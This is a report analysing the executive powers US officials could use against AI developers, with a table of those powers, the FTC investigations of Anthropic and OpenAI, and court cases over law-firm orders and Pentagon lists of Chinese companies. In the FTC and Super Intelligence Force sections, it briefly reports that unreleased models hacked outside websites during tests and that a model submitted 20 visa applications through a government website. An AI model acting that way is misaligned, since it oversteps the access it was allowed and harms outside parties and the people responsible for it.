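The executive branch has many other ways to hurt a company, which makes an official's request harder to refuse. Officials can demand the company's documents, suspend its security clearances, refuse visas to its engineers or investigate its foreign investors. They have used some of these powers on technology companies and threatened to use others, while a few appear only in the work of lawyers and researchers. The table lists them roughly in order of how easily an official could use them today.

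| Power | What officials need first | What it could do to an AI developer | Speed | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations (FTC Act, antitrust and securities laws) | A possible violation | Force it to produce documents and witnesses, and perhaps later to delete a model | Demands take days, lawsuits years | Happened: Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 |
| Security clearances (Executive Order 12968) | A doubt about national security | End its classified work | Immediate | Happened: SentinelOne, 2025 |
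| Visas (8 U.S.C. § 1182(f)) | A presidential finding that entry would harm US interests | Make foreign engineers costly or impossible to hire | Days | Happened: a charge on employers generally, 2025 |
| Federal money, land and permits (many statutes) | Usually a decision by one agency | Cost it a grant or a building site | Days to stop a project | Threatened: Elon Musk's companies, 2025 |
| Bargains over licences and ownership (no single statute) | A company that needs a licence or a grant | Take a share of its revenue or stock | Weeks | Happened: Nvidia, AMD and Intel, 2025 |
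| Sanctions (IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. § 1701 onwards) | A declared emergency with a foreign source | Cut off foreign customers or investors | Immediate | Happened: TikTok, 2020, until courts intervened. For AI models, commentators only |
| Foreign technology rules (Executive Order 13873) | A supplier tied to a foreign adversary | Ban that supplier's components | Months | Happened: Kaspersky, 2024 |
| Foreign investment review (50 U.S.C. § 4565) | A foreign investment that threatens national security | Block or unwind the investment | Up to about four months | Happened: TikTok's owner, 2020 |
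| Closure of equipment (47 U.S.C. § 606(c)) | A proclaimed war or emergency | Shut or seize its data centres | Immediate | Commentators only |
| Invention secrecy orders (35 U.S.C. § 181) | A patent application that could harm national security | Stop it publishing the invention | Months | For AI, commentators only |
| Nationalisation (no current statute) | In practice, a new law | Take ownership of it | Unknown | Commentators only |

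### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Section 5 of its founding act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. According to the legal survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the FTC could argue that releasing a model without proper safety practices is unfair. In earlier settlements, it has made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data, which would probably hurt an AI developer more than a fine.

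The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, a subpoena for documents or testimony, long before any lawsuit. The company faces no penalty for ignoring the demand unless the FTC persuades a court to enforce it, but the company has to hire lawyers and start searching its files well before then.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. The FTC was also looking at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for information about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

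The FTC has a plausible reason to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, because unreleased models from both companies had hacked outside websites during tests, and a developer that advertises careful safeguards may have misled its customers if those safeguards failed. But these incidents were not the original reason for the investigation. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its best-known incident in July.

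Walker also reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said AI companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding regulation, which would give the leading companies a "moat" against smaller competitors. A lawyer for Anthropic would want to quote this as evidence of retaliation, because calling for regulation is protected speech. However, Ferguson was criticising the whole industry, and an enforcer of competition law has good reason to worry about rules that keep competitors out.

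On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the demand appeared to confirm the warning. But an FTC spokesperson told her that people at other, unnamed AI companies had received demands too. Unless those demands were much narrower, the timing is weak evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic.

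Ferguson also helps run the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. In response, the task force told all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A developer might comply anyway, because Ferguson also decides whom the FTC investigates.

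### The FTC's demand to Media Matters

Under Ferguson, the FTC has already had one demand blocked as probable retaliation. Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the news media, reported in November 2023 that X had shown companies' ads next to antisemitic posts and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" and X sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded documents from Media Matters, but federal courts blocked both demands.

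The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand on 20 May 2025 for 20 categories of material, including budgets, Media Matters' methods for evaluating news sources, and the documents exchanged in its litigation with X. The law required the FTC to state which violation it was investigating, but it did not. Media Matters sued in June, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the demand in August.

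The FTC asked the appeals court to suspend her order, and lost 2–1 in October. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) shows what evidence can connect an investigation to speech. The demand was very broad, asked about editorial decisions and gave no legal reason. It arrived during two years of lawsuits and official inquiries prompted by the article. While seeking the chairmanship, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He then hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth".

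Judge Justin Walker dissented. The FTC had sent 17 demands in an investigation of whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain media, and Media Matters received only one of them. The article was 18 months old and did not mention the FTC. No decision-maker at the agency was on record as saying anything about Media Matters before the investigation. These are substantial points, especially the other 16 demands. The majority replied that the FTC had not shown that those demands were as broad as the one sent to Media Matters.

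The majority also stressed that its conclusion was preliminary. Media Matters would still have had to overcome the presumption that officials act in good faith, and the FTC might still have proved that it would have sent the demand anyway. No court decided these questions. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC had withdrawn the demand when it moved to dismiss its own appeal, a week after oral argument in April 2026.

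The two sides explain the withdrawal differently. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters, along with demands to two other groups that track misinformation, after settling related claims against major advertisers. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC feared a damaging precedent. By its account of the settlement, the FTC promised never to send it a similar demand. Both explanations may be partly true, because the advertiser settlement gave the FTC a convenient time to drop a case it seemed likely to lose.

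It took Media Matters almost three months to get the injunction and nearly a year to get rid of the demand. In the meantime, some groups stopped working with it, and it held back from reporting on the FTC. The agency caused this harm without having to prove or even allege a violation.

An AI developer would find it difficult to repeat this victory. Courts normally won't hear a company's objections to an FTC demand until the agency tries to enforce it. Judge Sooknanan made an exception because the demand was already suppressing journalism. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls such an early injunction "almost unheard of". The Supreme Court has since ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, and Media Matters argued that the decision supports early challenges (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

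Anthropic would also have to show that the FTC's demands had made it speak less. It might say it now hesitates to publish reports on its models' misbehaviour because the agency could use them as evidence. That is plausible, but the demands are mainly about security incidents, whereas the demand to Media Matters was largely about how it chose and checked its stories.

### Antitrust and securities cases

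Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024, under President Biden, it used this power to order Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A demand for an AI company's records therefore does not by itself show that this administration is hostile to the company.

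The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law, and AI companies may have made themselves easier targets by asking Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down AI development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration was hostile to the idea. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that customers have already sued four developers, alleging that their public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. An official could open an investigation on the same theory, treating the companies' statements about safety as evidence of a conspiracy. It would be hard to tell whether the official objected to the alleged agreement or to the companies' views on safety.

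A monopoly case against one developer would be less convincing. Ferguson said in August that competition among language model developers looked healthy (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) concluded that antitrust law is hard to use for anything except protecting competition, because judges expect evidence about markets.

AT&T's purchase of Time Warner supports that view. The Justice Department sued to stop it in November 2017, after Trump had repeatedly attacked CNN, which Time Warner owned. AT&T suspected political motives, but the judge refused to make the government hand over its communications with the White House. AT&T won in June 2018 because the government had not proved that the merger would harm competition. AT&T never established why the government had sued, and the lawsuit delayed the deal for months.

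The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Its oversight of Anthropic grew when the company listed on the stock market in November, because public companies must regularly report on their business and risks. If Anthropic's executives play down or exaggerate a dangerous incident, the SEC can investigate whether they misled shareholders. Musk accused the SEC of using such inquiries to harass him over his posts about Tesla, but in 2023 a federal appeals court found no evidence of this. The SEC had asked about posts that could move Tesla's share price, which is an ordinary part of its job.

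### Security clearances and visas

The president controls access to classified information, and under Executive Order 12968 an official grants it only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security. Companies need a facility clearance as well as clearances for individual employees. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance. An official could suspend it in a day, which would stop the company from doing classified work even for an agency that wanted Claude.

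Trump has already used this power against a technology company. In April 2025 he revoked the security clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances at organisations linked to Krebs, naming SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked. This put pressure on Krebs through his employer, and he resigned within days. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, but a developer with a large classified business would have more to lose. Trump has also suspended clearances at law firms that opposed him.

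Visa rules affect AI developers more broadly because so many of their researchers come from abroad. Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, 8 U.S.C. § 1182(f), lets the president suspend the entry of any group of foreigners if he finds that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". In September 2025 Trump used it to require employers to pay $100,000 with many new petitions for H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers. The fee applied to employers in general, so it was not retaliation against any of them.

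But his proclamation also let the homeland security secretary exempt all the workers at a particular company if this was in the national interest. The secretary could grant that exemption to one AI developer and quietly refuse it to another. The second company would struggle to prove discrimination, because most employers never received the exemption either.

The State Department can also reject individual visa applicants. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the department had told consular officers to check whether H-1B applicants had worked in areas like content moderation or online safety, and to refuse those it considered complicit in censorship. Some AI safety staff have done this kind of work at social media companies. The instruction was based on applicants' past jobs rather than their new employers' opinions, but it would affect a developer with a large safety team more than one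 without.

### Federal money, land and permits

In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. He did not carry out the threat. The government relies on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to launch military satellites and carry astronauts, and this dependence probably protected Musk better than a lawsuit would have. Anthropic was briefly in a similar position as the only supplier of AI for classified systems, but the Pentagon could replace Claude within months.

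The president can also attach conditions to federal contracts. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that courts generally uphold such conditions if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. His power to attach conditions to grants is less clear, because the Constitution gives Congress control over spending. The paper suggests that a contract clause could even bar contractors from dealing with companies that ignore certain safety rules, and that courts would probably allow it. Hegseth tried to impose a boycott of Anthropic without any such clause or rule. A president who went through the procurement system and applied the clause to every developer would have a better chance of keeping it in force.

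Developers also need land and electricity for their data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal sites for them, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A company needs a lease to build on government land, and officials may decline to sign it. Federal officials have less influence over projects on private land, because state and local governments issue many of the approvals. Some of these projects may still need a federal permit, for example if they affect wetlands.

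A federal agency can quickly interrupt construction. In August 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind project near Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete, citing national security among other concerns. A judge let work resume a month later. The developer of a half-built data centre might also win in court, but would have to pay for idle chips and workers while it waited.

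### Payments from Nvidia and AMD, and a share of Intel

An official who can refuse an export licence can also ask for something in return for granting it. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 AI chips in China. The government had stopped those sales in April by requiring licences. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20 per cent.

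The arrangement had two obvious legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. But the two companies with the clearest right to sue had agreed to pay, because keeping 85 per cent of the revenue was better than having none. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the deal into effect. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

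Trump later changed the arrangement. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, exempting many that stay in the country. Nvidia's chips are made largely in Taiwan, so the government can collect its share as an import duty when they pass through the United States on their way to China. The tariff is easier to defend than a revenue share because it relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports for national security.

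On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. The two men met four days later, and Tan kept his job. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion in the company, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of about 9.9 per cent. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, mostly under a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing.

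The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received a five-year right to buy a further 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel stops owning a majority of its chipmaking business. Intel had won the grants under different terms, and it negotiated the new ones while Trump was calling for its chief executive to step down. Trump did have a reasonable argument that taxpayers should get something for billions in subsidies. He said afterwards that he would make similar deals "all day long".

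An AI developer could face the same kind of bargain whenever it needs an export licence, federal land or an end to an investigation. Anthropic's promises to get the June export controls lifted were about security and cooperation with the government, not money or shares. A payment would be harder to justify as a security measure, because giving the government 15 per cent of the revenue does not make a dangerous model safer.

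### Emergency sanctions and rules on foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A contract dispute with an American company would not qualify, but foreign hackers' use of its models might. The president may not need a new declaration. When Biden proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, he relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

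Under IEEPA, a president could bar a developer from serving foreign customers or accepting foreign investment, with immediate effect. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. For a company with customers worldwide, such an order would be at least as serious as the June export control letter.

However, Congress excluded personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA. In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions that followed, partly because of this exception, since TikTok's users share videos and other information. Legion LegalTech argued in its June lawsuit over Fable 5 that the model's answers are informational materials too. The government would reply that the model is a service that can write hacking tools, and courts have not settled the question. Harvard Law Review argues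 that IEEPA is an even shakier basis than export law for the action against Fable 5, because of this exception and because sanctions law has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

The Supreme Court narrowed the president's powers under IEEPA on 20 February 2026, a week before Trump banned Anthropic from federal work. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. The Court considered both the meaning of "regulate" and the rest of the statute (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the central distinction as between regulating trade and taxing it, a power the Constitution leaves to Congress.

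The Supreme Court's ruling that IEEPA does not authorize presidential tariffs gives AI developers only limited protection. It suggests that the Court will not let a president derive large new powers from one general word in a statute, which would help a company facing an unusual order. But the president can still use IEEPA to block or prohibit foreign transactions, which *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (National Law Review, 2026) describes as the statute's main use. He could therefore stop a developer's foreign sales altogether under IEEPA, but probably could not take 15 per cent of the revenue from them.

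Trump also used IEEPA as the basis for Executive Order 13873 in May 2019. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the technology creates an undue risk to the United States. In June 2024 the department used the order to ban Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software there. Kaspersky had to stop new sales within a month and updates for existing customers by the end of September.

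The order is poorly suited to retaliating against an American developer because it covers only risks that come from a foreign adversary. Commerce could still ban a component the developer relies on. A start-up that had built its product on an open-weight Chinese model might have to rebuild it, while Anthropic, which trains its own models, would be much less exposed. The rules normally let the affected companies respond before a final decision, so a ban would probably take months.

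### Foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. If it finds a threat to national security, it can negotiate conditions, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. The power comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire with the rest of that law. Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology or data.

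AI developers raise so much money that they often seek some of it abroad. Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a past investment even if nobody submitted it for review, so an official could threaten a company with a review of an old funding round. But the official would need evidence that the foreign investor created a national security risk, and a small passive shareholding usually falls outside the committee's authority.

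*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written around 2024, counted six deals that presidents had blocked since 2012 on the recommendation of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Three involved the chip industry. Trump also used this power against a media company in August 2020, when he ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. A full review takes up to about four months, which makes it a slow punishment, but a company that needs money for its next data centre may not be able to wait that long.

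The president can also demand a continuing role in a company as a condition of approving a foreign deal. In June 2025 Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel after the companies gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer might let him veto where it trains its models. Trump could ask for one only if the developer needed approval for a foreign deal.

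### The remotest powers

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 was written with radio in mind. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can close or take over devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that this might cover most of the computers used for AI, but calls such a use unlikely and unprecedented. A judge would probably hesitate to treat a data centre as a navigational aid.

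Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention in a patent application if publication would harm national security. Fischer and colleagues thought in 2021 that some secrecy orders on AI might already exist, since the orders are usually secret. But a developer can avoid the law by keeping a method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Fischer and colleagues also discussed the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, under which certain information is classified from the moment someone creates it. Applying that rule to AI would require a new law, which many legal experts would consider unconstitutional.

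Nationalisation would be the most drastic step and has the weakest legal basis. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law that let him do so in wartime. Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills, and he lost in the Supreme Court. A president who wanted to nationalise Anthropic or OpenAI would almost certainly need a new statute, and the government would have to pay the shareholders fair value.

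Commentators have mostly imagined something less formal. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build the most advanced AI. He expected the companies to join it more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and its large contractors. The executive could use export licences, clearances and investigations to push a company a long way toward such a relationship without buying any shares.

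## How courts treated earlier blacklists of law firms and Chinese companies

The two Anthropic rulings are recent and other judges may still overturn either one, so earlier blacklists give a better idea of when courts strike one down. Four American law firms sued over orders that Trump signed against them in 2025, and all four won in the trial court. Since 2021, Chinese technology companies have sued over Pentagon lists of military-linked companies, with mixed results.

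### The orders against four law firms

Trump signed an order against Perkins Coie on 6 March 2025, and similar orders against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey over the next five weeks. Each firm had worked with people or causes he disliked. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in that election. According to The Hill, Jenner & Block had employed Andrew Weissmann, a member of Mueller's team, and Susman Godfrey had helped Dominion Voting Systems win a settlement from Fox News after the 2020 election.

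According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. The disclosure rule was especially dangerous because law firms earn most of their money from private clients. An aircraft maker that used Jenner & Block for a patent dispute had to wonder whether it would lose its air force contracts. Hegseth's later order to defence contractors put pressure on Anthropic in much the same way.

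Four federal district judges in Washington, two appointed by Democratic presidents and two by a Republican, permanently blocked Trump's orders against law firms in May and June 2025. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell wrote that no president had issued such an order against a law firm before. She held that Trump had punished Perkins Coie for protected speech, denied it due process and interfered with its clients' right to counsel. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates relied mainly on the First Amendment. He wrote that the order "makes no bones about why it chose its target", namely the firm's causes, clients and a lawyer it once employed.

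In 2025, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the order against WilmerHale "in its entirety". Judge Loren AliKhan ruled that the order against Susman Godfrey was illegal retaliation and violated the First Amendment, according to The Texas Lawbook.

The government argued that the president may decide whom to trust with classified information. That could explain the suspended security clearances, but not the rest of the orders. They could also have kept a tax lawyer who never sees classified documents out of a meeting at a federal building, and would have required her clients to report that they had hired her firm.

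The law firms could prove why they were punished more easily than Anthropic could. Trump's orders stated his complaints about the firms' work, and there was no contract negotiation that could explain the orders instead. Anthropic had both criticised the Pentagon and refused a contract clause it wanted, so judges could disagree about which had caused the punishment. An AI developer punished only for its public statements would be in nearly the same position as the law firms, except that it could not rely on a client's right to counsel.

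### The appeal and the security clearances

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings. On 2 March 2026 it told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop the appeals, then changed its mind almost at once. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the department wants the judges to review each section of the orders separately, so that some can be upheld even if others are struck down.

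The section on security clearances is the part of Trump's law firm orders most likely to survive. Much of a two-hour hearing on 14 May was about that section (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Paul Clement, the firms' lawyer, said that Trump had skipped a 13-step analysis that the executive branch usually carries out (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). Judge Rao, who later joined the majority against Anthropic, questioned whether precedent left the court any room to resolve the clearance dispute (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*).

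The same day, the judges heard the related case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers who had lost his own security clearance. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the government had cancelled it in retribution for his work, without the process it gives other people. The government barely contested that motive, arguing instead that the executive branch alone decides who may hold a clearance. In June, the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation that supported Zaid, still listed his case as awaiting a decision.

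If judges cannot review a president's reasons for revoking a security clearance, the president could end an AI developer's classified work without making the findings that the supply chain statutes require.

### The nine firms that settled

Nine other large firms made deals with Trump. They promised to change or scrap their diversity programmes, hire lawyers from across the political spectrum and provide a total of nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes the administration supports, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. Trump had signed an order against only one of them, Paul Weiss. He withdrew it within a week in return for promises that included $40 million of free work. The other eight settled before he signed any order against them, and each pledged at least $100 million.

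Settling can be rational even for a firm that is almost certain to win in court. Suppose a firm earns $2 billion a year, a third of it from government contractors, and a tenth of that business leaves as soon as the president signs an order against the firm. It loses about $67 million a year. A judge may block the order within days, but she can't make the clients come back, and the firm usually can't sue the government for the lost fees. Settling for a pledge of $100 million in free work over three years would cost about $33 million a year at the firm's normal rates, and less in practice because its lawyers would have done some free work anyway.

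The calculation leaves out the risk of further demands. A firm that has settled has shown that pressure works, and has little protection if the president wants more. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, cites reports that Trump's personal lawyer, Boris Epshteyn, tried to get the firms to help negotiate trade deals. But Masnick also notes that it is unclear how much of the promised free work the firms have done, and that the legal commentator David Lat thinks the deals have not turned out so badly for them.

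The blacklists also harm people other than their targets. Lat found that large firms were mostly missing from lawsuits against Trump's policies. Small firms have taken on a disproportionate share of these cases, partly because they are less afraid of retribution, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*.

An AI developer has similar reasons to settle, since its customers can also leave before a judge rules, but it may have to give up more. A law firm can do free work for one cause and go on representing its other clients as before, whereas a developer that agrees to remove a model's restrictions changes what the model may be used for. Its competitors will then find it harder to keep their own restrictions.

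### Xiaomi and Luokung in 2021

The Pentagon's lists of Chinese companies began with a 1998 law, Section 1237, which Congress widened in 2004 to include companies linked to the Chinese military or government ministries. The Pentagon did not name any companies under it until June 2020. That November, Trump signed an order barring Americans from investing in listed companies.

The Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company on 14 January 2021, six days before Trump's first term ended. When Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon produced only a two-page document to justify the listing, according to Thompson Hine's *Company Designated as a Communist Chinese Military Company Obtains Court Injunction* (2021). The main evidence, according to the Cato Institute, was that a Chinese ministry had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as an "Outstanding Builder" of Chinese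 socialism, and that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare.

Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing in March 2021. He interpreted "affiliated with" to mean that somebody in the Chinese state effectively controlled the company or shared common ownership with it. An award to a businessman does not show control, and a phone maker has ordinary commercial reasons to invest in 5G. Contreras found no rational connection between the evidence and the statute. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list (*U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*, 2021).

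The Pentagon misspelled the name of Luokung, a Chinese software company, when it listed the company. Correcting the error delayed the investment ban until 8 May, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Court Calls Into Question Securities Restrictions* (2021), which Luokung's own lawyers wrote. Judge Contreras blocked the listing on 5 May (*Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2021). Luokung dropped its lawsuit in June, after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again.

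### A broader law

By then, Congress had passed a replacement, Section 1260H, which lets the Pentagon list companies that the Chinese military neither owns nor controls. It covers "military-civil fusion contributors", including companies that knowingly receive Chinese government help through science and technology programmes begun by China's military planners.

Congress broadened the law again in December 2024. The statute now covers companies "affiliated with" various Chinese bodies, and defines the phrase as "in close formal or informal association", a much looser standard than the control Contreras had required. The amendments also require the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it lists, and allow it to show judges classified evidence without showing the company.

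A listing has also become more damaging. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and other laws restrict their access to homeland security contracts and energy funding. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to the list, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

### Hesai and DJI

Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. Government lawyers reportedly concluded that they could not win (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*). In October the Pentagon cancelled the listing and immediately issued a new one with more evidence.

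Judge Paul Friedman upheld Hesai's new listing in July 2025. He cited lidar's military uses and the company's cooperation with Chinese agencies, according to EVMagz. He read Section 1260H as requiring the Pentagon to show that a company both met one of the listed criteria and contributed to China's defence industry. In September he also upheld the listing of DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones.

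The evidence against DJI came partly from a news article. A Chinese planning agency with military connections had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and the article described the subsidies and tax breaks available to such centres. DJI objected that this did not prove it had received any, but on 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that the evidence only had to be adequate to a reasonable person, even if a judge would have reached a different conclusion.

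DJI also asked why the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said had the same status and made products with military uses. Garcia answered that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. An AI developer might get the same answer if it complained that officials had restricted its model but not equally capable ones. The comparison would be more useful in a retaliation case, where it could help show that the official explanation was false.

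But DJI won on another point. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how the company contributed to China's defence industry, and Friedman had supplied reasons from elsewhere in the record and from the government lawyers' arguments. The D.C. Circuit held that a judge may not do this, because the decision belongs to the Pentagon and courts must review it based on the reasons the Pentagon gave at the time. It sent the case back so that Friedman could examine the classified explanation.

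Hesai won more four days later. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. A listing harms a company's reputation and excludes it from government contracts, which together trigger the right to due process. DJI had lost its due process claim because it argued only that the stigma kept it out of its whole line of business, which was implausible given its share of about 90 per cent of the global consumer market.

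Neither company's court victory removed it from the list. The court cited national security in leaving Hesai's listing in force while the Pentagon gave the company a chance to respond. The Pentagon had already put both companies on its June 2026 list.

### The Pentagon's mistake about WuXi AppTec

A court can block a careless decision even when the statute behind it is broad. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing of a Chinese company that develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. The Pentagon had concluded that a Chinese state fund owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi, but its sources showed that the fund had put 5.32 per cent of its own money into WuXi shares. By WuXi's calculation, the fund held about 0.001 per cent of the company.

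The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had carried out studies with Chinese universities and a military hospital. The documents listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory and the University of Michigan in a more central role. Boasberg observed that, by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan would be a Chinese military company too.

WuXi's customers began leaving within days of the listing. The government pointed out that the losses were small beside the company's $6.7 billion in annual revenue, and that some customers had only paused their projects until WuXi came off the list. Boasberg was not persuaded, because a customer that has moved a drug to another manufacturer has to repeat expensive tests to move it back. An AI developer could more easily argue that lost customers are hard to win back if its model is built into a weapon system, where switching takes months of testing, than if the customer can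 switch models in an afternoon.

### What predicted the result

These cases are too few for a reliable formula, especially since Contreras and Friedman each decided two of them. Still, the results follow a pattern:

| Target | Public statement of motive | Record | Definition the target had to fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four law firms | Complaints about their clients and lawyers | Mostly the accusations in the orders | None | Orders blocked, government appealed |
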